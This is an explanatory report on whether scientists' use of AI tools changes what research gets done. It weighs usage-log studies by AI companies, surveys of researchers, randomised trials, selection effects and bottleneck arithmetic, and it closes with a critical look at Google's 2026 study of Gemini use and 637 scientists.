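# Does AI use by scientists change what science gets done? Evidence from usage logs, surveys, experiments and publications

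## The question and the kinds of evidence

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) to read papers, draft manuscripts, write code, analyse data and look for new research questions. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, an announcement from the summer of 2026, reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. Economists care about this because scientific progress drives long-run growth, and some have found signs that new ideas are getting harder to find. AI might reverse that trend, but some critics fear it could steer researchers towards incremental work on familiar problems, since the models are trained on the existing literature. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that people have so far debated this with little data. Most of the large studies of scientists' AI use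 date from 2026.

Whether AI changes what science gets done is a bundle of four questions:

1. Does AI change how fast scientists do research?
2. Does it change which tasks take up their time?
3. Does it change which questions individual scientists choose?
4. Does it change how wide a range of topics science as a whole covers?

AI use could change how fast scientists work, how they spend their time, or what they study, and an answer about one settles little about the others. A biochemist who drafts papers twice as fast may go on studying the same protein. A statistician may stop writing code, spend the saved hours checking AI-written code, and finish no sooner. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in a Google DeepMind essay on AI agents, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing experiments and analyses that their agents ran overnight. That would greatly change how they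 spend their time but might not change what they study.

Individual choice can widen while the overall range of research narrows. Suppose ten scientists each work on a different topic, and each asks an AI tool for a second one. If the tool proposes the same topic to all ten, each scientist now has two topics, but half of the group's effort goes into a single topic, assuming they split their time evenly. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports a warning about this sort of crowding from Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, who says that AI-assisted ideas could gather around the same popular subjects. According to Physics World, the sociologist James Evans and colleagues think AI tools have a similar effect for a different reason, by pulling research towards areas that already have plenty of data.

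### Three kinds of tool

"AI" refers loosely to various technologies. *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, 2026), a guide for science journalists, advises reporters to learn the strengths and weaknesses of each. Three of them are relevant to this report.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text to write, answer questions and produce code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that when academic scientists use ChatGPT to develop specific research questions, they typically enter a rough question and ask for a sharper version.

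A specialised model does one kind of scientific prediction or simulation. The best-known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A biologist can use the predicted shape to decide which part of a protein to alter in the next experiment. Google describes a related model, AlphaMissense, as a catalogue of genetic mutations that helps researchers pinpoint the causes of disease.

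A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an LLM that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and corrects them over many steps with little supervision. An economist might give one a folder of survey data and ask it to re-run the main analysis under a dozen different assumptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of those about how to do it.

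Providers usually have a record of chats and agent sessions, because these pass through their servers. But a laboratory can run many specialised models on its own computers, and the only public trace may be a citation or a line in a paper's methods section. A study of chatbot logs therefore misses most protein prediction, and a study of papers that used "AI methods" may have very little to do with chatbots. Codreanu and colleagues tried to cover both kinds of tool by using Gemini logs alongside citation data for more than 2,600 specialised models.

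### How a log study works

A usage log is a provider's record of what people asked its AI tool to do. Logs are useful because they capture behaviour as it happens, including behaviour nobody thought to ask about. The research institute Ai2 examined queries sent to Asta, its AI research assistant, and found that scientists did not always use it as its developers had expected (*How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*, 2026).

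Most of what people send to chatbots has nothing to do with science, so the analysis begins with a filter. Google's study combines Gemini use with a survey of more than 600 scientists. Codreanu and colleagues started with about 15 million interactions, removed those unrelated to work and those for education, and kept the occupations where research is concentrated. Because those occupations also include many non-scientists, they then applied a further classifier for scientific work. Such a filter is bound to make mistakes, since a student's homework question about a gene can look exactly like a geneticist's. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by studying people enrolled in a programme for academic researchers, who must verify their affiliation. This gives more certainty about who the users are, but the sample is limited to people who applied for an AI tool.

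Next, a classifier, usually an LLM itself, labels each message or session with a category, such as a field or a task. The tasks come from a task taxonomy, a fixed list drawn up beforehand. In Anthropic's account of its own tool for analysing conversations, a researcher who wants to know what kind of advice people seek asks Claude, which answers the question for each sampled conversation. The researcher sees only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), OpenAI's team likewise looked only at the labels and did not read the scientists' messages or ChatGPT's replies.

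This protects unpublished work but makes errors hard to catch. Anthropic found that results depend on how a researcher words the question, and that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category without anybody noticing. Some questions that outside groups had tested successfully on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

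Researchers can partly check a classifier by testing it on invented transcripts whose correct labels they know in advance. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of about 207,000 research sessions, created 5,000 such transcripts. According to the summary by 박 (2026), *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, the classifier picked the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Real sessions are probably messier than invented ones. Findings about whole fields or broad groups of tasks therefore deserve more trust than findings about a single narrow task.

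The last step is to compare a task's share of AI use with its share of scientists' time. 박 reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of the research sessions in Claude's general interface, against an estimated 27.6% of the time scientists spend on research. So scientists use Claude for analysis somewhat more often than the time they spend on it would predict. The comparison does not measure the time saved. And because shares add up to 100%, a large increase in requests for code will shrink the share of writing even if everyone asks for as much help with writing as before.

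The result also depends on whether the analyst pools all messages or averages across scientists. If one scientist sends 900 messages, all about code, and another sends 100, all about writing, then 90% of the messages concern code, but the average of the two scientists' shares is 50%. Liao and colleagues report the average scientist's share, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the result. Neither method accounts for how much work each message requests, which can range from adding a comma to a day's work by a coding agent.

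A bigger limitation for studying the direction of research is that logs record requests and replies but not what scientists later do with them. A scientist who asks for five hypotheses and spends two years testing one leaves much the same initial record as a scientist who forgets all five. Logs do contain follow-up requests, which Liao and colleagues use to measure how often scientists ask for clarification, checks or revisions, but these don't cover laboratory work. 许 reports that Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

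Access is also limited, because the companies that sell the tools hold the logs and mostly decide what to study with them. Anthropic acknowledges that in its published analyses it has often pursued its own questions rather than outsiders'. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design studies on roughly 250,000 Claude conversations, and it checked their findings only for privacy, confidentiality, misuse and accuracy. This is a welcome start, but the outsiders also saw only aggregated categories.

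### Surveys, experiments and publication records

Surveys can cover what usage logs miss. In a single survey, researchers can ask scientists about tools from several companies, why they dropped a project, and how long they took to check an AI tool's output. But to say whether AI made them faster, scientists have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it, which nobody observed. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts such estimates. According to 许, Glynn told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity poorly.

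Forecasts are even weaker evidence of what has already happened. In its survey, OpenAI asked scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% of 250 respondents expected AI to bring it sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this measures expectations, not observed acceleration.

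In an experiment, researchers decide who gets the tool or which text each participant sees. If they give access at random, the people with and without it should be alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to the access, allowing for chance. Other experiments test ideas rather than the tool, for instance by having scientists rate hypotheses from people and from AI. Those ratings are evidence about whether AI can propose something worth studying, but they don't show whether anyone will study it.

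Experiments offer this clarity, but their scope is narrow. They tend to last months, while a change of research direction can take years. They also have trouble showing how AI affects the range of science as a whole, because giving a tool to only a few hundred people cannot reproduce a world in which all their competitors have it too and may be getting the same suggestions.

Publication records, meaning papers, citations, patents and grant proposals, are the natural place to look for changes in the range of topics scientists study, since they cover whole fields over decades. An analyst can place millions of papers on a numerical map of topics and measure how widely they spread. But Codreanu and colleagues observe that finished outputs arrive late and track adoption imperfectly. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that most journals allow AI in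 writing if authors declare it, but that few authors declare it. When authors don't disclose AI use, analysts must infer it from the wording of a text or the methods it names. Publication records also rarely include abandoned projects, which might reveal a good deal about how scientists choose what to study.

### Selection effects

Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have differed from the rest beforehand. Differences between the two groups in logs, surveys and publication records may therefore reflect who chose to use AI rather than any effect of using it. Randomised experiments are designed to remove this selection effect.

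Scientists who use AI can publish more than those who don't, even if AI has no effect on their output. Suppose four of ten scientists publish six papers a year each and the other six publish two each. Three of the prolific four, perhaps because they have more to write, and one of the other six adopt an AI tool that doesn't change how much they publish. The users still average five papers a year, (6 + 6 + 6 + 2) / 4, while the non-users average about 2.7, (6 + 2 × 5) / 6, which a careless reader would take as evidence that AI nearly doubles output.

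Comparing each scientist with their own past gives the right answer in this example, because nobody's output changed. It can still fail when the reason for adopting the tool would also raise output, as when someone takes up a coding agent because a large new dataset has just arrived. Studies of research direction have the same problem. People who enjoy switching topics may also enjoy trying new software, so a study could wrongly attribute their topic changes to AI.

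In OpenAI's announcement, nearly 7% of requests from scientists in the top 20% of AI use within their field were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, against 3.5% for other researchers. OpenAI describes the heavy users as taking on more ambitious work, but the difference could also arise because scientists with ambitious projects have more reason to use AI heavily. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of coding agents in social science, run by Anthropic. Voluntary adopters produced more research than non-adopters, but randomly assigned access led to 14% more projects started and no more papers.

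### The bottleneck arithmetic

Even a real and large gain on one task may do little for research as a whole. Liao and colleagues make the general point that faster work on some tasks has limited effects if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks, the stages that limit how much gets finished.

Let a project take one unit of time, and let one task take up a share s of it. The other tasks take 1 − s. If the task becomes k times faster, it now takes s/k, and the project takes 1 − s + s/k. The whole has become

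1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. With s = 0.3 and k = 3, the task shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the project from 1 to 0.8, and the speed-up is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Tripling the speed of nearly a third of the work makes the whole a quarter faster. Raising k to 10 brings the figure only to about 1.37. As k grows without limit, s/k vanishes and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − s), or about 1.43. No improvement in that task alone can get past this ceiling.

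The value s = 0.3 is close to a real estimate, in which data analysis takes 27.6% of research time. At that share, instant analysis would make research at most 1.38 times faster. But in the dataset behind that estimate, 63.4% of scientists' time goes to activities such as teaching and reviewing, as 박 notes, so analysis takes only about a tenth of their total working time. Instant analysis would therefore make their work as a whole at most roughly 1.11 times faster.

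Scientists also spend time checking and correcting the tool's output, which lowers the gain further. If this verification time is a share v of the original project time, the project takes 1 − s + s/k + v times as long as it did without AI. In the worked example, v = 0.1 cuts the speed-up from 1.25 to 1.11, and v = 0.2 eliminates it. According to 许, about 45% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey said that the need to check or correct answers limited the value of AI.

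The formula also shows that speeding up one task changes the share of time each task takes. In the worked example, the faster task falls from 30% of the project to 12.5% (0.1 out of 0.8), and everything else rises to 87.5%, even though no one has decided to work differently. If physical experiments are the slow part, scientists can come up with hypotheses faster than they can test them. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues did report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

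By speeding up some tasks, AI may also affect which questions scientists choose. For example, two projects might each take ten months, with data analysis taking eight months of the first and one month of the second, which is otherwise fieldwork. If analysis becomes three times faster, the first project takes about 4.7 months and the second about 9.3. A scientist under pressure to publish then has a new reason to prefer the project that is mostly analysis, although this example doesn't show how many would act on it.

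## Surveys of researchers: who uses AI and for what

Research institutes, journals, publishers and professional associations have surveyed scientists about AI. Unlike usage logs, these surveys include people who never use AI. The publishers aren't entirely neutral, since some are developing AI products for researchers, but they have less at stake in the adoption figures than OpenAI or Google.

*Nature* polled researchers in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (2024). Of 1,649 active researchers, 33% had never used a generative tool such as ChatGPT at work, 27% had used one only a few times, and 6% used one every day.

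Nine months later, daily use looked much more common, at least in Germany. In June 2024, an anonymous survey went out to all employees of two large research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. In the journal *Research Policy*, Marina Chugunova, Dietmar Harhoff and colleagues analysed the 6,215 complete responses from researchers. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that 25.9% of the researchers used AI tools at least daily and 22.2% never used them for work. The institute calls the sample broadly representative of the two organisations, but its summary gives no response rate. The questions covered AI tools in general, so some daily users may have meant tools other than chatbots.

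Liao, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found in *LLMs as Research Tools* that 81% of 816 published authors had used an LLM somewhere in their research. (The first author, Zhehui Liao, is not the Chris Liao who led OpenAI's study.) The team recruited through Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers where authors can claim their profiles, and emailed 107,346 authors between November 2023 and April 2024. About 1.6% clicked the survey link, and fewer than 1% of those invited remained after dropouts and a quality filter. Among respondents who gave their field, 40% were computer scientists.

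### Which tasks

Liao, Antoniak and colleagues asked about LLM use for six kinds of task. The most common were seeking information (49% of respondents used LLMs for this at least occasionally) and editing text (45%). The most common specific use was fixing grammar or awkward phrasing, which almost half reported. Most respondents had never used an LLM to clean or analyse data (69%) or to generate it (73%).

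In the German survey, the most common uses of AI included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers. Researchers used AI more for the tasks they spent the most time on, where a given speed-up would save the most time. Of the researchers surveyed, 50.4% reported using AI to speed up their work, but the survey did not measure whether it did.

Chugunova and colleagues tested prompt writing directly by showing respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asking them to write a prompt that would get an LLM to identify it. A prompt passed if at least one of ten attempts produced the right answer or a suggestion to upload the picture. Only 21% of the researchers met this lenient standard. But describing a picture in words is an unusual task, and a chemist who fails at it may still write good prompts about chemistry.

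Reading still ranks near the top in later surveys. Elsevier's *Researcher of the Future* (2025) surveyed more than 3,200 researchers in 113 countries and reports that 61% use AI to find and summarise research, 51% for literature reviews, 41% to draft grant proposals and 38% to analyse data. These can't be shares of the whole sample, because only 58% had used AI for work. If they are shares of that 58%, about 35% of all respondents used AI to find and summarise research (0.61 × 0.58) and about 22% to analyse data.

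Policy researchers report using AI for data analysis much more than Elsevier's respondents do. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a US professional body, surveyed members and non-members in April and May 2026 and received 322 responses (*2026 AI Survey*, 2026). The full answers, in APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results*, imply that 67% had used AI for literature reviews in the past year, 64% for coding and 57% for data analysis. Roughly 72% of those who had tried AI for coding found it very or extremely useful, compared with 42% of those who had tried it for data analysis. The difference between Elsevier's 22% and APPAM's 57% is not evidence of a trend, because 69% of APPAM's respondents use quantitative methods and would have more data to analyse than the average researcher.

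APPAM also found that 29% had used AI coding tools or coding agents. Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists earlier in the year found that 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). APPAM's category is broader because it includes tools that only suggest lines of code.

Most of this use involves general chatbots. In Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), a survey of 2,430 researchers, 80% used mainstream tools like ChatGPT and 25% used AI research assistants. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) describes a survey in which general-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools respondents named. The "specialised" tools in these comparisons mostly help people find papers or edit text, so the publishers'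 figures provide very little information about specialised models like AlphaFold.

### Who uses AI more

Younger researchers in the German survey used AI more often than older ones. Springer Nature collected 10,480 responses in March 2026 and found that around 48% of researchers with under three years' experience frequently used AI for gathering information and editing papers, compared with around 34% of those with 20 years or more. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), which covers 760 scientists who program, also found the highest use among student research assistants. But the correlation between programming experience and use was only −0.12, so programming experience is a weak predictor of whether a scientist uses AI.

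In their abstract, Liao, Antoniak and colleagues describe junior researchers as heavier users of LLMs, but their statistical tests found no significant difference in use by seniority. Only about 70 of their respondents had three years' experience or less, so the survey could easily have missed a modest gap. These junior researchers did see more benefit in LLMs, rating it 3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.76 among those with 11 years or more.

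Non-native English speakers used LLMs significantly more than native speakers for editing, but not for any other task, including writing text from scratch. Overall use differed most clearly by race, with non-White researchers reporting more frequent use than White researchers.

The evidence on gender is mixed. Dorta-González and colleagues analysed *Nature*'s 2023 data and found that women used generative AI about 7% less than men, after adjusting for field, career stage and other factors. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues found no significant gap in use, though women and non-binary researchers considered LLM use less acceptable. In the German survey, women used AI less, which Chugunova and colleagues attribute mainly to women being less familiar with the tools. Chugunova says in the Horizons interview *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision* that women who have explored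 AI use it just as often as men, but that she can't tell from the data why fewer women explore it. But people become familiar with a tool largely by using it, so comparing only men and women who are equally familiar with AI may remove much of the gap that needs explaining.

The ranking of fields also differs between surveys. In *Nature*'s 2023 poll, AI use was highest in computer science, engineering and mathematics, and lowest in the social sciences and humanities. In Wiley's 2025 survey, physical scientists were among the most likely to use AI, while mathematics, statistics and the humanities were among the slower fields, according to Briefly's *AI is saving time and money in research*. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues found that computer scientists were more comfortable than other researchers admitting that they used LLMs, but did not find that they used them more.

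A researcher's daily tasks may matter as much as their field. Chugunova told Horizons that the German respondents fell into three types: line managers, analysts and "doers", who carry out manual and technical work. The doers were the most sceptical. Chugunova finds this unsurprising because AI offers them little. It also fits the view that physical experiments are a bottleneck.

### Barriers and expectations

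The barriers German researchers mentioned most were legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a shortage of suitable tools (16.6%). Legal uncertainty mattered most to people with a lot of administrative work, such as managing staff. In APPAM's survey, 80% chose concerns about accuracy, reliability or usefulness, and 61% chose privacy, security or compliance. APPAM's percentages are higher mostly because its survey let people select every barrier that applied, whereas the German figures count only each person's top two.

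Barriers don't necessarily keep people from using AI. Dorta-González and colleagues found that researchers who reported barriers used generative AI 11% more than those who didn't, probably because heavier users had run into more barriers.

Researchers grew more wary of AI between Wiley's 2024 and 2025 surveys, but they also used it more. The share worried about inaccuracies and hallucinations rose from 51% to 64%. In 2024, researchers believed AI outperformed humans in more than half of the uses Wiley listed, but by 2025 that had fallen to less than a third. Use for research and publication rose from 45% to 62%, and 85% reported in 2025 that AI had made them more efficient.

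Some of this use may be reluctant. In June 2026 Nature published a poll of 1,907 scientists, nearly half of whom felt negative about AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Scientists Feel Super Negative About AI, New Poll Finds* reports that 63% thought the risks of using tools such as LLMs to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, but almost 60% believed they would fall behind without AI. Most of the scepticism concerned generative tools rather than models built for a specific use, according to *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO, Nature poll reveals* (2026). High adoption is therefore weak evidence that scientists think AI improves science, since they may use it because their competitors do.

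Of the German researchers surveyed, 69.2% thought AI would transform or even revolutionise their field within a decade. They were more divided on whether it would be good for society, with 40.6% expecting more opportunities than risks and 22.2% the reverse. The institute reports that they also disagreed about how AI would affect breakthrough innovation, skills, and equity among researchers.

AI could make research more equitable in some ways and less in others. Many of Liao, Antoniak and colleagues' respondents volunteered that LLMs help people who struggle to write in English or can't afford an editor. But access to the better tools may depend on money. Only 11% of Springer Nature's respondents had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and 36% of APPAM's respondents used accounts they paid for themselves.

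### Why the adoption figures disagree

Surveys by Wiley, Elsevier and APPAM each produced a figure of 84%, but they measured different things. Wiley measured how many researchers use AI at all, Elsevier how many have ever used it for work or any other purpose, and APPAM how many used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year. The table compares the main figures.

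| Survey | Data collected | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, as reanalysed by Dorta-González and colleagues | Sept 2023 | 1,649 | Ever used generative AI at work | 67% |
| | | | Used it daily | 6% |
| Liao, Antoniak and colleagues | Nov 2023 – Apr 2024 | 816 | Ever used an LLM in research | 81% |
| Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | June 2024 | 6,215 | Uses AI tools for work | 78% |
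| | | | Uses them at least daily | 26% |
| Wiley | Aug 2025 | 2,430 | Uses AI at all | 84% |
| | | | Uses it for research and publication | 62% |
| *Researcher of the Future* | Aug – Sept 2025 | 3,234 | Ever used AI for any purpose | 84% |
| | | | Used it for work | 58% |
| Springer Nature | Mar 2026 | 10,480 | Frequently uses AI for gathering information and editing | Nearly 50% |
| APPAM | Apr – May 2026 | 322 | Used a general-purpose assistant for research in the past year | 84% |
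| | | | Uses AI tools daily or almost daily | 33% |

The share of researchers counted as AI users depends most on how often they must use AI to count. In the German sample, 78% report any use and 26% report daily use. The share also depends on the purpose of use, as Elsevier's two figures show, and asking about a single activity can lower it further. Academica's *Researchers split on AI use in academic writing* describes a *Nature* survey of over 5,000 researchers on writing and peer review, in which overall adoption remained low.

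Reported adoption also depends on who is surveyed. Elsevier found that 69% of researchers in China had used AI for work, against 58% worldwide, so a survey with more Chinese respondents would tend to report higher adoption. Elsevier corrects for this by weighting responses by geography. OpenAI surveyed people already enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so its survey can't measure adoption among scientists in general. Codreanu and colleagues report that nearly half of the scientists in Google's survey used AI daily, but that figure depends on which scientists Google reached.

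A survey is easier to interpret when the invitations go to people on a known list. *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (2025) started from a list of everyone who had published in any of 50 sociology journals over five years, then surveyed a random sample of them along with everyone who had published "computational" work. Such a list makes it possible to calculate the response rate and to weight the answers so that computational authors don't count too heavily. APPAM advertised its survey through social media, a newsletter and an email from its president, so its 322 respondents don't represent a clearly defined group.

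Even with a perfect mailing list, a survey can mislead if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors, and 81% of the respondents had used LLMs. Suppose that only half of the people emailed had used LLMs, and that 1.2% of the users but 0.3% of the others completed the survey. The overall response rate would then be 0.75%, almost exactly the actual rate, and 80% of the respondents would be users (0.6 / 0.75). The true share of users could therefore be near 50% if users were four times as likely to respond, or higher than 81% if critics were more likely to respond.

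*Nature*'s 2023 poll probably had this problem. Only about 5% of the scientists emailed responded, and 48% of the final sample worked directly on studying or developing AI. Dorta-González and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by controlling for whether respondents did such work. This makes comparisons between respondents fairer, but it can't provide the views of people who didn't respond.

Some researchers may conceal their AI use. Nearly half of the journal authors surveyed by Oxford University Press did not fully acknowledge how much they used AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). An anonymous survey should catch more of this use than declarations in papers, though perhaps not all of it.

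Given these differences, the best evidence of growth comes from organisations that repeat their own surveys. The share of researchers using AI for research and publication rose by 17 percentage points in a year in Wiley's surveys, and the share using it for work rose by 21 points, from 37% to 58%, in Elsevier's. Wiley's sample also more than doubled over that time, so some of its increase may be due to a change in who answered.

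### What researchers report about research direction

Most of these surveys barely cover whether AI changes what researchers study. APPAM asked how useful AI had been for five tasks: literature reviews, coding, data analysis, qualitative analysis and preparing to teach. It did not ask about choosing a research question. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues included "ideation and framing", but that category combines finding an idea with deciding how to present it.

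In surveys that cover the early stages of research, many respondents are reluctant to use AI for them. *Researcher of the Future* reports that 54% of respondents to Elsevier's survey would not use it to design experiments. The publisher's announcement, *Elsevier’s global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025), adds that researchers are less inclined to use generic AI tools for creative tasks such as generating hypotheses. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) found that nearly three-quarters of 457 software engineering researchers used generative AI for research, but far fewer used it for research design than for writing, summarising or coding. These researchers have the skills to use the tools, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason they use them less for design.

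Part of the reluctance seems to be ethical. Liao, Antoniak and colleagues asked how acceptable each use would be if LLMs never hallucinated and always credited their sources. Even then, ideation and framing scored only 2.9 out of 5, the lowest of the six categories, while most others scored at least 3.4. Better models may not remove this objection, although opinions could have shifted since early 2024.

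Testing ideas was among the most common uses in the German survey, which seems to point the other way. But a researcher can test an idea with a chatbot without getting the idea from it. A physicist who asks for objections to a planned experiment may end up with the same experiment, a better one or none, and only the last two would affect what science gets done. A survey would need a follow-up question to distinguish these outcomes.

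APPAM's results do contain one sign of a change in topics. Nineteen percent of respondents said they were already studying AI itself, and another 14% planned to. The topics included AI in public services and the effects of automation on workers. These researchers are responding to AI's spread through society, which could change what they study even if they never use a chatbot. The share in the whole profession may be lower, because people who study AI have more reason to answer a survey about it.

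AI tools could also make some questions practical to study for the first time. Chugunova told Horizons that scholars in the humanities and social sciences can now use AI to analyse collections of text they couldn't have studied before, and that it helps researchers read outside their disciplines. This is an expert's impression, not a survey result. To check it, researchers could ask scientists to name a project they began because AI made it possible, and one they dropped or put off to make room for it.

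## Google's study of Gemini use and 637 scientists

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom and asked whether AI affects the choice of research questions, a question few of the surveys above included. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released the study, *AI in Science*, in September 2026. It also draws on about 15 million interactions with Gemini and an inventory of 2,690 specialised models. The team classified all three sources with a single task taxonomy to compare the tasks scientists give Gemini with those the specialised models perform.

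Only the survey provides direct evidence about research direction, so the study's findings on direction depend on what 637 scientists said about themselves and their fields.

### How the team found scientific work in the logs

The 15 million interactions come from a broader study of how people use Google's AI, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). The sample covers the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and the interface other software uses to send requests to Gemini. According to Google's *Understanding the AI economy*, more than a billion people use these services each month, and the sample spans over 150 countries.

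Codreanu and colleagues isolated scientific work with the filter described earlier, whose three stages select for work, research-heavy occupations and scientific content. This left about 360,000 conversations, or 2.4% of the total, according to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

The third stage, which is the hardest, uses a classifier that builds on the Frascati Manual, an international guide to what counts as research and development. Under the manual, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. These criteria suit a whole project better than a single chat. If an ecologist pastes in an error message and asks for a fix, the request may not show that the code is for a study of bird migration. The classifier could therefore miss many short coding and editing requests, which would inflate the share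 of requests with obviously scientific content.

Scientists also appear to use Gemini more than most workers do. Sina reports that the share of Gemini use from six research-intensive groups of occupations is about 1.8 times their share of employment. For the core life, physical and social science occupations, the ratio is about 2.7. Since the interactions are de-identified, Google presumably inferred people's occupations from what they asked, so some of the "scientists" may be other people asking scientific questions.

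### Are LLMs and specialised models complements?

Sina reports that quantitative data analysis and modelling made up about 42% of the scientific conversations. Writing up and communicating research was the next most common use. Scientists also used Gemini for research code, statistics, literature reviews, experimental procedures and project management.

The specialised models in the inventory do different jobs, mainly prediction, simulation, classification and data generation, in areas ranging from protein structure and genomics to medical imaging and weather forecasting. They cover all 26 fields in OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, and 83% of its subfields. Presumably a subfield counts as covered if it has at least one model, so the 83% would show how widely the models have spread, but not how good or popular they are. Codreanu and colleagues also found that papers cite the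 models heavily. Scientists may cite a model they used, compared with their own, or only mentioned, so the survey is better evidence of use. The scientists surveyed used specialised models about as much as coding assistants.

Sina gives the example of a life scientist who uses an LLM to search the literature, write data-processing scripts and run statistical tests. The same scientist might use AlphaFold to predict a protein's structure and another specialised model to simulate how its atoms move.

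Codreanu and colleagues conclude that LLMs and specialised models are economic complements, meaning that making one cheaper or better raises demand for the other. If they were substitutes, it would lower that demand. For example, laboratories might run more protein predictions once Gemini could write the code to prepare the inputs.

The main evidence that LLMs and specialised models are complements is that they overlap little in the tasks they do. This is a good reason to think they aren't close substitutes, but it doesn't establish that using one leads scientists to use the other more. A stronger test would be whether scientists use specialised models more after gaining access to an LLM.

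Sina reports that both kinds of tool seem to do "data analysis" under broad labels, but that they overlap less once the team splits research into narrower tasks. Narrower categories would reduce the measured overlap between almost any two tools.

Still, the conclusion is plausible, and AI agents may make it more so. Google's *Gemini for Science* describes a bundle that lets agents use more than 30 life science databases and tools, including a database of AlphaFold's predicted structures. If scientists can look up a structure by asking an agent, better agents should increase the use of AlphaFold's predictions.

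### Who answered the survey, and who ran it

The team recruited the 637 scientists through online panels, and Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that frequent AI users may therefore be overrepresented. Panel members have typically signed up to take surveys online, so they are probably more comfortable with software than the average scientist. Among respondents, 46.6% used AI daily, 30.6% weekly, 15.5% sometimes, and 7.2% rarely or never.

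That last group is only about 46 people. One way to test whether AI causes the changes that scientists report would be to check whether non-users report them too. But in a group this small, chance could move a result by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The comparison would also be subject to selection effects, since scientists who avoid AI may do different kinds of research.

Google has a commercial interest in the results. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, including James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. On 15 September, the day Google publicised the findings, Manyika promoted the company's AI work in *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026). The claim that LLMs and specialised models are complements suits Google, which offers both. *Google Cloud will sell specialist AI models built for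 science* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Google would sell another company's models for drug discovery, materials science and chip-making alongside its own Gemini for Science.

Google's academic partner, MIT FutureTech, seems less enthusiastic. The group's paper *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (March 2026) listed the sweeping predictions of AI company leaders and described the group itself as "cautiously ambivalent".

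The less flattering findings are somewhat more credible, because Google has little commercial reason to report that AI pushes scientists towards safer projects. This argument is weaker for the finding that validation is becoming a bottleneck, because Google DeepMind had already made that claim in July in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers.

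### What remains of seven hours a week

About three-quarters of the respondents said AI saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week. That average covers only researchers who reported net savings, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the others saved nothing, the average across all respondents would be about 5.2 hours (0.75 × 6.9), and lower if AI slowed some of them down.

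Codreanu told Hall that, among scientists who save time by using AI, 89% use more than a tenth of the saved time to check what the AI produced, and 46% use more than a quarter.

These bands only set limits on the average. The table assumes that everyone who saves time saves seven hours, before subtracting the time they spend checking. The low case puts everyone at the bottom of their band, and the high case at the top. The middle case uses the midpoints of the first two bands and a guess of 40% for the third.

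| Share of saved time spent checking | Share of time-savers | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 11% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% to 25% | 43% | 10% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Over 25% | 46% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| Average share spent checking | | 15.8% | 26.5% | 57.9% |
| Hours left out of seven | | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

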